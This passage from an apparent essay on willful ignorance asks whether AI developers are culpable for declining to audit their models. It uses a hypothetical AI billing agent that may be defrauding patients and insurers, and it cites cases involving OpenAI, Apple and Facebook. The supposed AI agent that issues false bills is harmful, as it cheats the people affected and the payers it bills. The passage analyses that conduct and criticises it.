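OpenAI's conduct in court is better evidence. The estate of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after a chatbot allegedly encouraged him, sued the company in August 2025. OpenAI answered that it had tested the model thoroughly before release, including for risks to users' mental health, and that the model had passed. Ramakrishnan reports that AI developers facing such suits have claimed that they took reasonable precautions, and that he found none arguing that the dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent. A developer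 that had refused to test its model could hardly use the same defence.

The plaintiffs also treat a lack of testing as a wrong. They allege that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to launch before a competitor. If a jury believed them, the tests OpenAI skipped would hurt it more than the tests it ran.

Ramakrishnan accepts that diligence helps to prove reasonable care. He counts this in favour of negligence over strict liability, since a company's lawyer can tell managers that testing may save them money later. But he thinks it only partly offsets the reasons not to look. A developer has good reason to want a record if it expects its model to pass or intends to fix whatever it finds. The reasons not to look apply more strongly to C, which thinks there is a 70% chance of bad news and has no plans to fix anything.

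C also faces less risk from negligence law than OpenAI does. Ramakrishnan explains that American negligence law mostly covers physical injury and allows claims for purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. He thinks courts should extend it to cases such as an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer. Until they do, fraud statutes are a bigger risk to C than an ordinary negligence suit. If C bills Medicare, ignorance won't help it much under the False Claims Act.

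### How much C saves by not looking

C's incentive not to audit can be strong. Suppose the agent has run for six months and, if it bills falsely, has cost patients and insurers $12 million, which C would have to repay if anyone proved it. Suppose also that outsiders have a 5% chance of proving it if C does no audit, and that C will certainly have to pay if it does an audit and finds false bills.

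If the agent is cheating, an audit raises C's expected repayment by $11.4 million, from $600,000 to $12 million. The chance of cheating is 70%, so C expects to save about $8 million by not looking. That is roughly 400 times the price of reading 1,000 claims, so fear of liability could easily be a stronger motive than the cost that stopped B.

But with or without an audit, C would owe the $12 million to people its agent had cheated. The audit only makes it likely that C will pay, so the $12 million isn't a penalty for looking.

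A company is penalized for looking only if it behaved at least as well as its competitors and paid more because it had looked. Punitive damages can have this effect, but C could avoid most of that risk by switching off the agent when it found false bills. A company that investigated a complaint and stopped the harm is hard to describe as recklessly indifferent.

The developer of a general-purpose chatbot may not be able to avoid the problem so easily. Suppose its tests show that one conversation in a million encourages self-harm. The developer halves the rate but can't reduce it to zero, and keeps the chatbot running because millions of people find it useful. Its files now show that it knew some users would be hurt. A competitor that never tested has a more dangerous product but less incriminating files. A jury might still decide that the first developer took reasonable care, but the developer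 can't be sure of that. Its complaint against the law is much stronger than C's.

Ramakrishnan suggests several ways for legislatures to change these incentives. For example, a developer that loses a lawsuit could owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the harm, or had not employed independent auditors. After a catastrophe, its directors could be personally liable for failing to employ them. He doubts that such measures would be enough, and the example supports his doubt. With a 5% chance of having to pay, C would need to face extra damages of $228 million, 19 times the losses, just to cancel the $11.4 million it saves when its agent is cheating. He concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate their risks and give independent parties the power to check that they do.

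### Whether bad incentives excuse C

C might say that it responded to incentives that legislators and courts created. If the law leaves a company better off not knowing, it seems unfair to blame the company for choosing not to know, especially when its competitors do the same.

This explains C's choice but doesn't justify it to the patients, who didn't write the law and lose the same money whether or not it is well designed. Most fraud is profitable when the chance of getting caught is 5%, but weak policing doesn't excuse it. C could also have switched off the agent without auditing anything, which the law doesn't discourage because it would have created no new knowledge and no incriminating report.

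A more sympathetic defence is that people shouldn't have to gather evidence against themselves. American law gives that protection to individuals, not companies, but some of its moral appeal may carry over. Even so, it would support only C's refusal to look, not its decision to file another 400,000 claims next month while it still suspects them.

The defence also depends on how courts treat ignorance, because C gains from not looking only if a court will treat it more leniently than a company that knew. C loses much of that advantage if courts apply the willful blindness doctrine to it. Henderson and colleagues wrote in 2023 that broader use of the doctrine would weaken the incentive not to inquire. Part of the case for equating blindness with knowledge is therefore practical, since doing so removes the reward for avoiding knowledge. But that argument would apply even if C were less blameworthy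 than a company that knew, so it can't show that they are equally to blame.

Bad incentives should excuse a developer more when looking would expose it to punishment and stopping isn't a reasonable alternative. The chatbot developer might deserve some leniency if it put off a study for a few months while looking for a way to run it confidentially, but much less if it had decided never to find out. C meets neither condition, so its bad incentives hardly excuse it, though they are a reason to change the law.

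### Verdicts on developer C

| View | Verdict on C | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted equal culpability | As bad as knowing, if refusing a check counts as deliberate avoidance | C's motive makes no difference |
| Sarch's restricted thesis | Probably as bad as knowing | Checking was easy and the possible harm was large |
| Husak and Callender | Wilfully ignorant, but guilty of a lesser offence | C wants to escape liability |
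| Luban | As bad as knowing, if C would have carried on anyway | Its ignorance would only be a prepared defence |
| Hellman | Ignorance culpable | Nothing in C's circumstances justifies staying ignorant |
| Wieland | As bad as a knower with an equally selfish motive | C would have refused a free and private check |
| Yaffe | Anywhere from practically as bad as knowing to much less bad | It depends on whether avoided repayments count as a benefit |
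| Separate offence of not inspecting | Guilty | C meets the definition with or without a bad motive |

C could argue, on Sarch's theory, that it has no duty to run the check because doing so might cost it $12 million. If we accepted this, a company's duty to find out would shrink as the number of people it had cheated grew. It makes more sense to leave out debts that C already owes and count only the $20,000, which puts C in the same position as B.

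Yaffe's model has more trouble with this. Suppose C plans to run the agent for another year. For B, the limit on *s*, its regard for others, was about 0.101. If the agent is cheating, C's refusal preserves $2.4 million of income and saves $11.4 million in expected repayments. Other people lose $24 million over the year, plus the $11.4 million that C would have repaid. The $20,000 check adds about $29,000 to C's side, because the chance that it prevents any harm is only 70%. So C prefers not to look if

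*s* × $35.4 million < $13.83 million

The limit on *s* is therefore about 0.39, almost four times B's. C looks far less callous than B only because it owes its victims so much money. Yaffe could avoid this by refusing to count escape from a just debt as a benefit, which would bring C's limit back to 0.101. That seems right, but he would need to explain why the model should leave out the unpaid debt and still count the income from the agent.

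The restricted-motive rule condemns C alone because only C needs to be ignorant. If an outsider told all three companies the truth, A and B would still have what they wanted, but C would lose the only thing its refusal was meant to protect. The rule singles out the use of ignorance as a tool, and there is something especially cynical about a company avoiding knowledge so that it can later say "we didn't know."

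It is less clear that C's cynicism makes its refusal so much worse than B's that B should escape. C seems to take the possibility of fraud seriously enough to plan for it, which makes its decision to carry on harder to forgive, but B's managers had the same estimate. Under the restricted-motive rule, C could also have escaped by refusing the check for B's reason, and the meeting minutes might look much the same in both cases.

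## When the stated reason is not the real or only reason

Developer C expects to save about $8 million by not auditing its billing agent, but it could easily say that it was protecting patients' privacy. If courts excused developers that cited privacy and blamed those that feared legal notice, C would cite privacy, and B probably would too. Courts would learn of the bad reason only when a company was unusually honest or its emails leaked.

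A false or incomplete stated reason is mainly a problem for theories that make a developer's actual motive decisive, such as Husak and Callender's. Under Hellman's or Sarch's theory, C gains nothing by pretending to care, though it can still exaggerate the harm of looking.

### Pretext and mixed motives

A stated reason is a pretext if the developer didn't act on it. C's reason would be a pretext if its managers never thought about the patients until they needed something to tell reporters. But people often have several reasons. Suppose another developer, F, has the same 70% suspicion and refuses to let anyone read its claims, both because its managers want to protect the patients and because they are afraid of what an insurer's lawyer would do with the results. If F says only that it is protecting privacy, its explanation is true but incomplete.

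Suppose a developer refuses to inspect its model's behaviour both to protect privacy and to avoid being put on notice of problems, and only the privacy reason would excuse the refusal. There are at least three ways to treat these mixed motives. The developer could lose its excuse if it had any bad motive at all, only if the bad motive was its main one, or only if it would have inspected the model without the bad motive.

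To compare these rules, suppose F's managers think the results of reading 1,000 claims would be worth $100,000 to the company. They refuse if their objections add up to more than that. The table shows four versions of F, with each objection measured by how much the managers would pay to avoid what they object to.

| Version | Weight of privacy | Weight of fear | Any bad motive | Main motive | Would F have looked without the fear? |
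|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | $120,000 | $50,000 | Loses excuse | Keeps excuse | No, so keeps excuse |
| F2 | $70,000 | $50,000 | Loses excuse | Keeps excuse | Yes, so loses excuse |
| F3 | $110,000 | $140,000 | Loses excuse | Loses excuse | No, so keeps excuse |
| F4 | $50,000 | $120,000 | Loses excuse | Loses excuse | Yes, so loses excuse |

The any-bad-motive rule seems too harsh on F1, whose fear did not affect what it did. Almost any company with a lawyer will have thought about lawsuits before opening 1,000 medical files. The rule would also encourage managers to leave lawyers out of these decisions.

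The main-motive rule is too lenient on F2. Its managers cared more about privacy than about lawsuits, but if they hadn't feared lawsuits, they would have read the claims and probably found the false bills. The third rule handles F2 correctly but gives an awkward result for F3, which was more afraid than concerned for patients but would have refused out of concern alone. That result seems tolerable if privacy was a good enough reason to refuse.

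American employment law contains versions of the first and third rules. Since 1991, an employee has been able to win a race or sex discrimination case by showing that race or sex was a motivating factor in a decision, even if the employer had other reasons. If the employer then proves it would have made the same decision anyway, the court can't award damages. In age discrimination cases, the Supreme Court held in *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009) that the employee must prove the employer would have decided differently if not for the employee's age.

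The arrangement for race and sex could work for developers. Every version of F will claim to be F1 or F3, and F has the best evidence about its own decision. So once a prosecutor or regulator has shown that fear of notice played a part, it seems fair to make F prove that it would have refused without it. (A criminal court might not allow that shift, since the prosecution normally has to prove the defendant's state of mind.)

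F's responses to other offers can also show which version it is. Suppose one offer is a completely private check, and another is an ordinary reading of the claims with immunity for whatever it finds. F1 would accept the private check and refuse the immunity deal, because only its privacy objection is strong enough to make it refuse. F4 would do the reverse. F2 would accept either offer, and F3 would refuse both. Real offers never separate the two objections this neatly, since the automated check costs more and an audit through a lawyer would still leave F knowing about the false bills.

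The "solely and entirely" wording in Jewell's jury instruction was more lenient than any of these rules. All four versions of F could escape under it, because concern for patients contributed to each refusal.

### Tests of sincerity

A good first step is to check what the developer's staff already do with the same data. If F's engineers read 5,000 claims last spring to fix formatting errors, it is hard to believe that reading 1,000 now would be too intrusive. The same doubt applies to a company that reads records to train its models or target advertising.

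The comparison has to be between data of the same class, though. Tom's Guide's *Real people at AI companies may be reading your private chats* warned consumers in November 2026 about who sees their conversations with services such as ChatGPT and Gemini. Customers with ZDR have different terms, so a developer that reads some consumer chats but won't open a hospital's ZDR traffic may be keeping its promises to both groups. Even within one class, customers may have agreed to one use of their data and not to another. Or the product team may never have asked the privacy team, in which case the privacy team's concern is sincere even though the product team was careless.

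A developer that cites privacy but refuses a less intrusive method probably has another reason for refusing. But we can't tell from the refusal what that reason is. F may have turned down the automated check because it feared the answer, because the check cost three times as much as human readers, or because nobody believed it would work.

The timing of a reason also helps show whether it is real. If F signed a confidentiality promise two years before the first complaint, it can't have invented the promise as an excuse, but a privacy memo written the week after the third complaint might be one. Still, people often don't think hard about opening medical files until somebody proposes it, so a late reason can be sincere. An early reason can also be standard contract language that no manager had in mind when F refused.

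For B, we can compare the cost of the check with the money available. The check would cost $20,000, less than 1% of the $2.4 million that the agent brings in each year, so cost is a suspicious explanation if the whole company made the decision. It is less suspicious if the decision belonged to a manager with $15,000 left to spend that quarter. The comparison only shows what the company could afford, and people inside companies often refuse to spend money that the company has.

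Internal documents can be the most direct evidence of a company's real reason, especially if the author didn't expect outsiders to read them. But they may contain one person's guess about someone else's decision. The absence of such documents proves little, because some companies train employees to write cautiously, and a company may claim that its lawyers' advice is privileged, as Meta did in the District of Columbia's case against it.

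### Apple's photo scanning

We can try these tests on Apple's handling of photos in iCloud, its online storage service, although the case doesn't involve an AI model's behaviour. Apple had a way to check the photos for known images of child sexual abuse but decided against using it, and gave privacy as the reason. Apple was able to look, at least at first, since Claims Journal's *West Virginia Sues Apple, Saying iCloud Distributed ‘Child Porn’* (2026) notes that iCloud data was not end-to-end encrypted until 2022. Users still have to opt in before their photos get that protection.

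In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compute a hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, for each photo being uploaded to iCloud and compare that hash with those of known abuse images. Apple would learn nothing about a user's photos until an account had about 30 matches. An employee would then look at the matching images and report the user if the images did show abuse. Apple put the chance of wrongly flagging any given account at less than one in a trillion per year.

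Many privacy advocates were appalled. In a letter on the website of the ACLU, an American civil liberties group, a coalition urged Apple to abandon the plan because governments would press it to search for other things. Apple abandoned it in December 2022. Apple (2023) later told a child safety group that it had consulted widely and concluded that such scanning was "not practically possible" without endangering users' security and privacy. It also warned that searching for one kind of content could lead to bulk surveillance.

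In February 2026, West Virginia sued Apple, alleging in *Attorney General v. Apple, Inc* (2026) that this explanation was false or misleading and a deceptive practice under consumer law. If the state is right, giving a pretext can itself break the law, so companies would face more legal risk for lying about their reasons. Attorney General JB McCuskey also said that Apple uses privacy as a "guise" for making money from storage, according to Fox News' *West Virginia sues Apple, accuses tech giant of letting iCloud become hub*.

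The state's best-known evidence is a chat from February 2020 in which Eric Friedman, who ran an anti-fraud team at Apple, told a colleague that the company had "chosen to not know in enough places where we really cannot say". Few company documents come closer to the language of willful blindness. But the state presents the chat as being about iCloud, and the longer transcript in Pixel Envy's *Tying Together Some Loose Threads*, a post on a technology blog, covers much more, including in-app chat and social features in other companies' apps. Friedman also didn't write why Apple had chosen not to know, and 18 months later the company announced a system for finding out. The closest he came to giving a reason was remarking that Apple's priorities were the inverse of those of Facebook, which he thought was good on safety and bad on privacy.

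The same blog post reports that Apple confirmed it had been checking email attachments for known abuse images since 2019. That need not conflict with leaving private photo libraries alone, since an attachment sent to someone else is arguably a different class of data.

The state offers a better comparison with Enhanced Visual Search, which Apple released in 2024 to help users find landmarks in their own photos by matching them against an index on Apple's servers. The state alleges that this feature uses the same or similar technology as the abandoned scanner. If so, Apple can't sincerely object to matching photos as such. But the feature uses encryption and other methods to protect users' data, and it exists to help the person searching. The scanner would have given Apple information about its users so that Apple could report them, which is what worried the critics.

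The timing evidence is mixed. In 2021, Apple promised to refuse any government demand to search for other material. Two years later, it cited the danger of wider surveillance as a reason for not scanning. Pixel Envy's *Apple Issues Statement Ahead of Heat Initiative Launch* (2023) remarked on the shift. It looks like a convenient change of mind, but Apple had made a very similar argument in 2016, when it refused to help the FBI unlock a terrorist's phone. The state quotes Apple's open letter from that dispute in its complaint. Since the argument predates the scanning plan, the confident promises of 2021 look more like the exception.

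Cost doesn't explain much of Apple's decision. Microsoft offers its detection tool free to qualified organisations (Maruf, 2026, *Apple allowed child sexual abuse materials on iCloud for years*), and Apple earned $93.7 billion in 2024. Given those earnings, storage fees from abusers also seem unlikely to have had much influence.

The state also alleges that Apple dropped the scanner to protect its brand. That is more plausible, but Apple's brand is built on privacy, which it used to advertise on billboards. A company that protects privacy because its customers will pay for it has a commercial motive but still wants to protect privacy. On the public evidence, Apple looks more like a company with mixed motives than one using a pretext. Its sincerity doesn't settle whether privacy was a good enough reason to leave the images undetected, especially after it had built a detection method that it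 described as private.

No court appears to have decided whether Apple was sincere. Apple's legal defence is that federal law and constitutional limits on searches prevent West Virginia from requiring it to search users' files (Legal Newsline's *Apple wants W.Va. child sex abuse case in federal court*). A federal court has sent the case back to state court, and Apple has filed a notice of appeal (Legal Newsline's *W.Va. CSAM suit against Apple remanded back to state court*).

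In a separate case, two abuse survivors called Apple's privacy concerns a pretext, according to the docket summary in Law360's *Amy et al v. Apple Inc*. Judge Noël Wise dismissed their suit in July 2026 under Section 230. The Next Web's *Apple wins dismissal of iCloud child abuse imagery lawsuit* reports that she found no federal law requiring Apple to scan. Goldman's commentary on the ruling, *Apple Defeats Liability for Not Scanning iCloud Items for CSAM*, calls Apple's reversal after building a scanner an apparent "unforced error" that confused the public and invited pressure from victims and governments.

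### The audit that Facebook did not carry out

In Facebook's case, we know what employees were worried about but not why the company decided as it did. In the autumn of 2018, researchers there proposed a public audit of features that might encourage compulsive use, such as autoplaying videos and endless feeds. Duffy describes the proposal in *Facebook researchers previously proposed studying whether features were ‘addictive,’ documents show*, using documents released in a federal lawsuit. The researchers wanted to involve outside experts, and one candidate was Tristan Harris, a former Google ethicist and a critic of the industry. Some employees were concerned that he might suggest changes the product teams wouldn't accept. Another document listed a possible loss of engagement among the trade-offs, but also benefits, including the chance to head off regulation.

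The company, now called Meta, never carried out the audit. A spokeswoman said it did other research on the subject, which led to parental controls and default safety settings for teenagers. She said its researchers had also met outside academics, including two named in the proposal. In May 2019, the company published a survey of 20,000 users. About 3% of American users reported problematic use, meaning they felt a lack of control over their use and had trouble with sleep, work or relationships because of Facebook. The rate was highest among teenagers and young adults.

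Facebook may have dropped the audit because it feared the results. The documents show that employees saw this risk, but Duffy reports none that gives the reason for the decision. Somebody may instead have thought that a survey would answer the question better, or had other priorities.

Facebook's 2019 survey of 20,000 people is some evidence that its stated reason wasn't a pretext, since a company determined not to know wouldn't have run the survey and published the results. But a survey of how users feel is less threatening than an audit of particular features, because it doesn't show the company which feature to remove. If Facebook chose the survey for that reason, its motive was to protect its product from change. That is different from wanting to save the cost of a check, and a company could have this motive without fearing a lawsuit. Any AI developer that suspects its most popular feature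 is harmful could have the same motive, and could easily describe it as a concern about cost.

These documents emerged in litigation that is still under way. Hamit (2026) reports in *US appeals court dismisses Meta, TikTok appeals in youth social media lawsuits* that an appeals court let it proceed in August without deciding whether the allegations were true.

### How people judge deliberate ignorance

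Jurors and the public also have to guess at motives. *A framework for blaming willful ignorance* (Kirfel, Gerstenberg and Zultan, 2025) reviews experiments on how they do it. People generally blame someone who chose ignorance more than someone who was ignorant by accident, but less than someone who knew. The review gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

People assign the extra blame partly because they doubt that the ignorance is real. In a study by Kirfel and Hannikainen, participants thought that willfully ignorant defendants knew more about their part in a crime than unsuspecting ones did. Even children, in experiments by Aboody and colleagues, judged that someone who turned down easily available information must already have known the answer. This would be a mistake in C's case, because its staff really are only 70% sure. A juror who assumed that C secretly knew would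 convict it of something it didn't do.

People also guess what someone who lacked information would have done with it. In an experiment by Kirfel, Bunk, Zultan and Gerstenberg, a chief executive launches a product without knowing that it is harmful. Participants thought he was more likely to have launched it even if he had known when he had chosen not to find out. Whether his ignorance was deliberate mattered less to them when the experimenters specified what he would have done.

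Someone who refuses information may have already decided, because information is useful for a decision only if it might change the decision. But if C is avoiding the truth because it would then have to stop, C is refusing the information precisely because it could change its decision.

Finally, people judge the character of those who choose not to know. Kirfel and Hannikainen asked participants to predict how defendants would act when dividing money with another person. Participants expected unsuspecting defendants to share equally and willfully ignorant ones to steal, but they rated the willfully ignorant as less antisocial than defendants who knew. Kirfel and colleagues summarize the study as finding that suspicion was enough to make ignorance incriminating, whether or not the suspicion was reasonable.

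Kovacevic, Bonalumi and Heintz found that people assigned less blame when finding out was expensive, and held ignorant people less responsible if they had shown that they wanted to know. B therefore has an incentive to tell a jury that its check was expensive, and C has an incentive to give the same reason. A developer that tried a small sample before giving up would deserve more sympathy than one that tried nothing, and would probably get it.

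These findings describe how people assign blame, which may not be how they should. The scenarios are also about individuals, such as a chief executive or a defendant. Participants might be quicker to assume the worst of a large company, or find it harder to imagine a company suspecting anything.

### Whose reason counts

Suppose that F's engineers propose the automated check. The privacy officer objects, a lawyer warns about legal notice, and the chief operating officer rejects the check because she honestly believes it costs too much. The natural starting point is the decision-maker's own reason, which was cost. But if she would have approved the check without the lawyer's warning, the fear of notice changed the outcome, even though she never shared it. If that fear were ignored, a company could hide its motives by having the lawyer advise "not recommended" and letting an executive sincerely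 give a different reason.

Refusals are harder to grade when a committee makes them. Suppose five directors vote unanimously against a check, two for privacy, two for cost and one out of fear of notice. No reason has a majority, and the board would have rejected the check without the fifth director's vote. If the vote is instead three to two, and one of the three voted out of fear of notice, that vote decided the matter. Even then, calling the whole company willfully blind because of one vote would be a stretch, unless the other directors knew the reason for it.

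For the same reason, we should be careful with remarks like Friedman's. He knew a lot about fraud on Apple's platforms, but his chat doesn't show that he had any say over whether Apple would scan photos. An engineer's message can be good evidence of what a company suspected and still be poor evidence of why its executives chose not to check.
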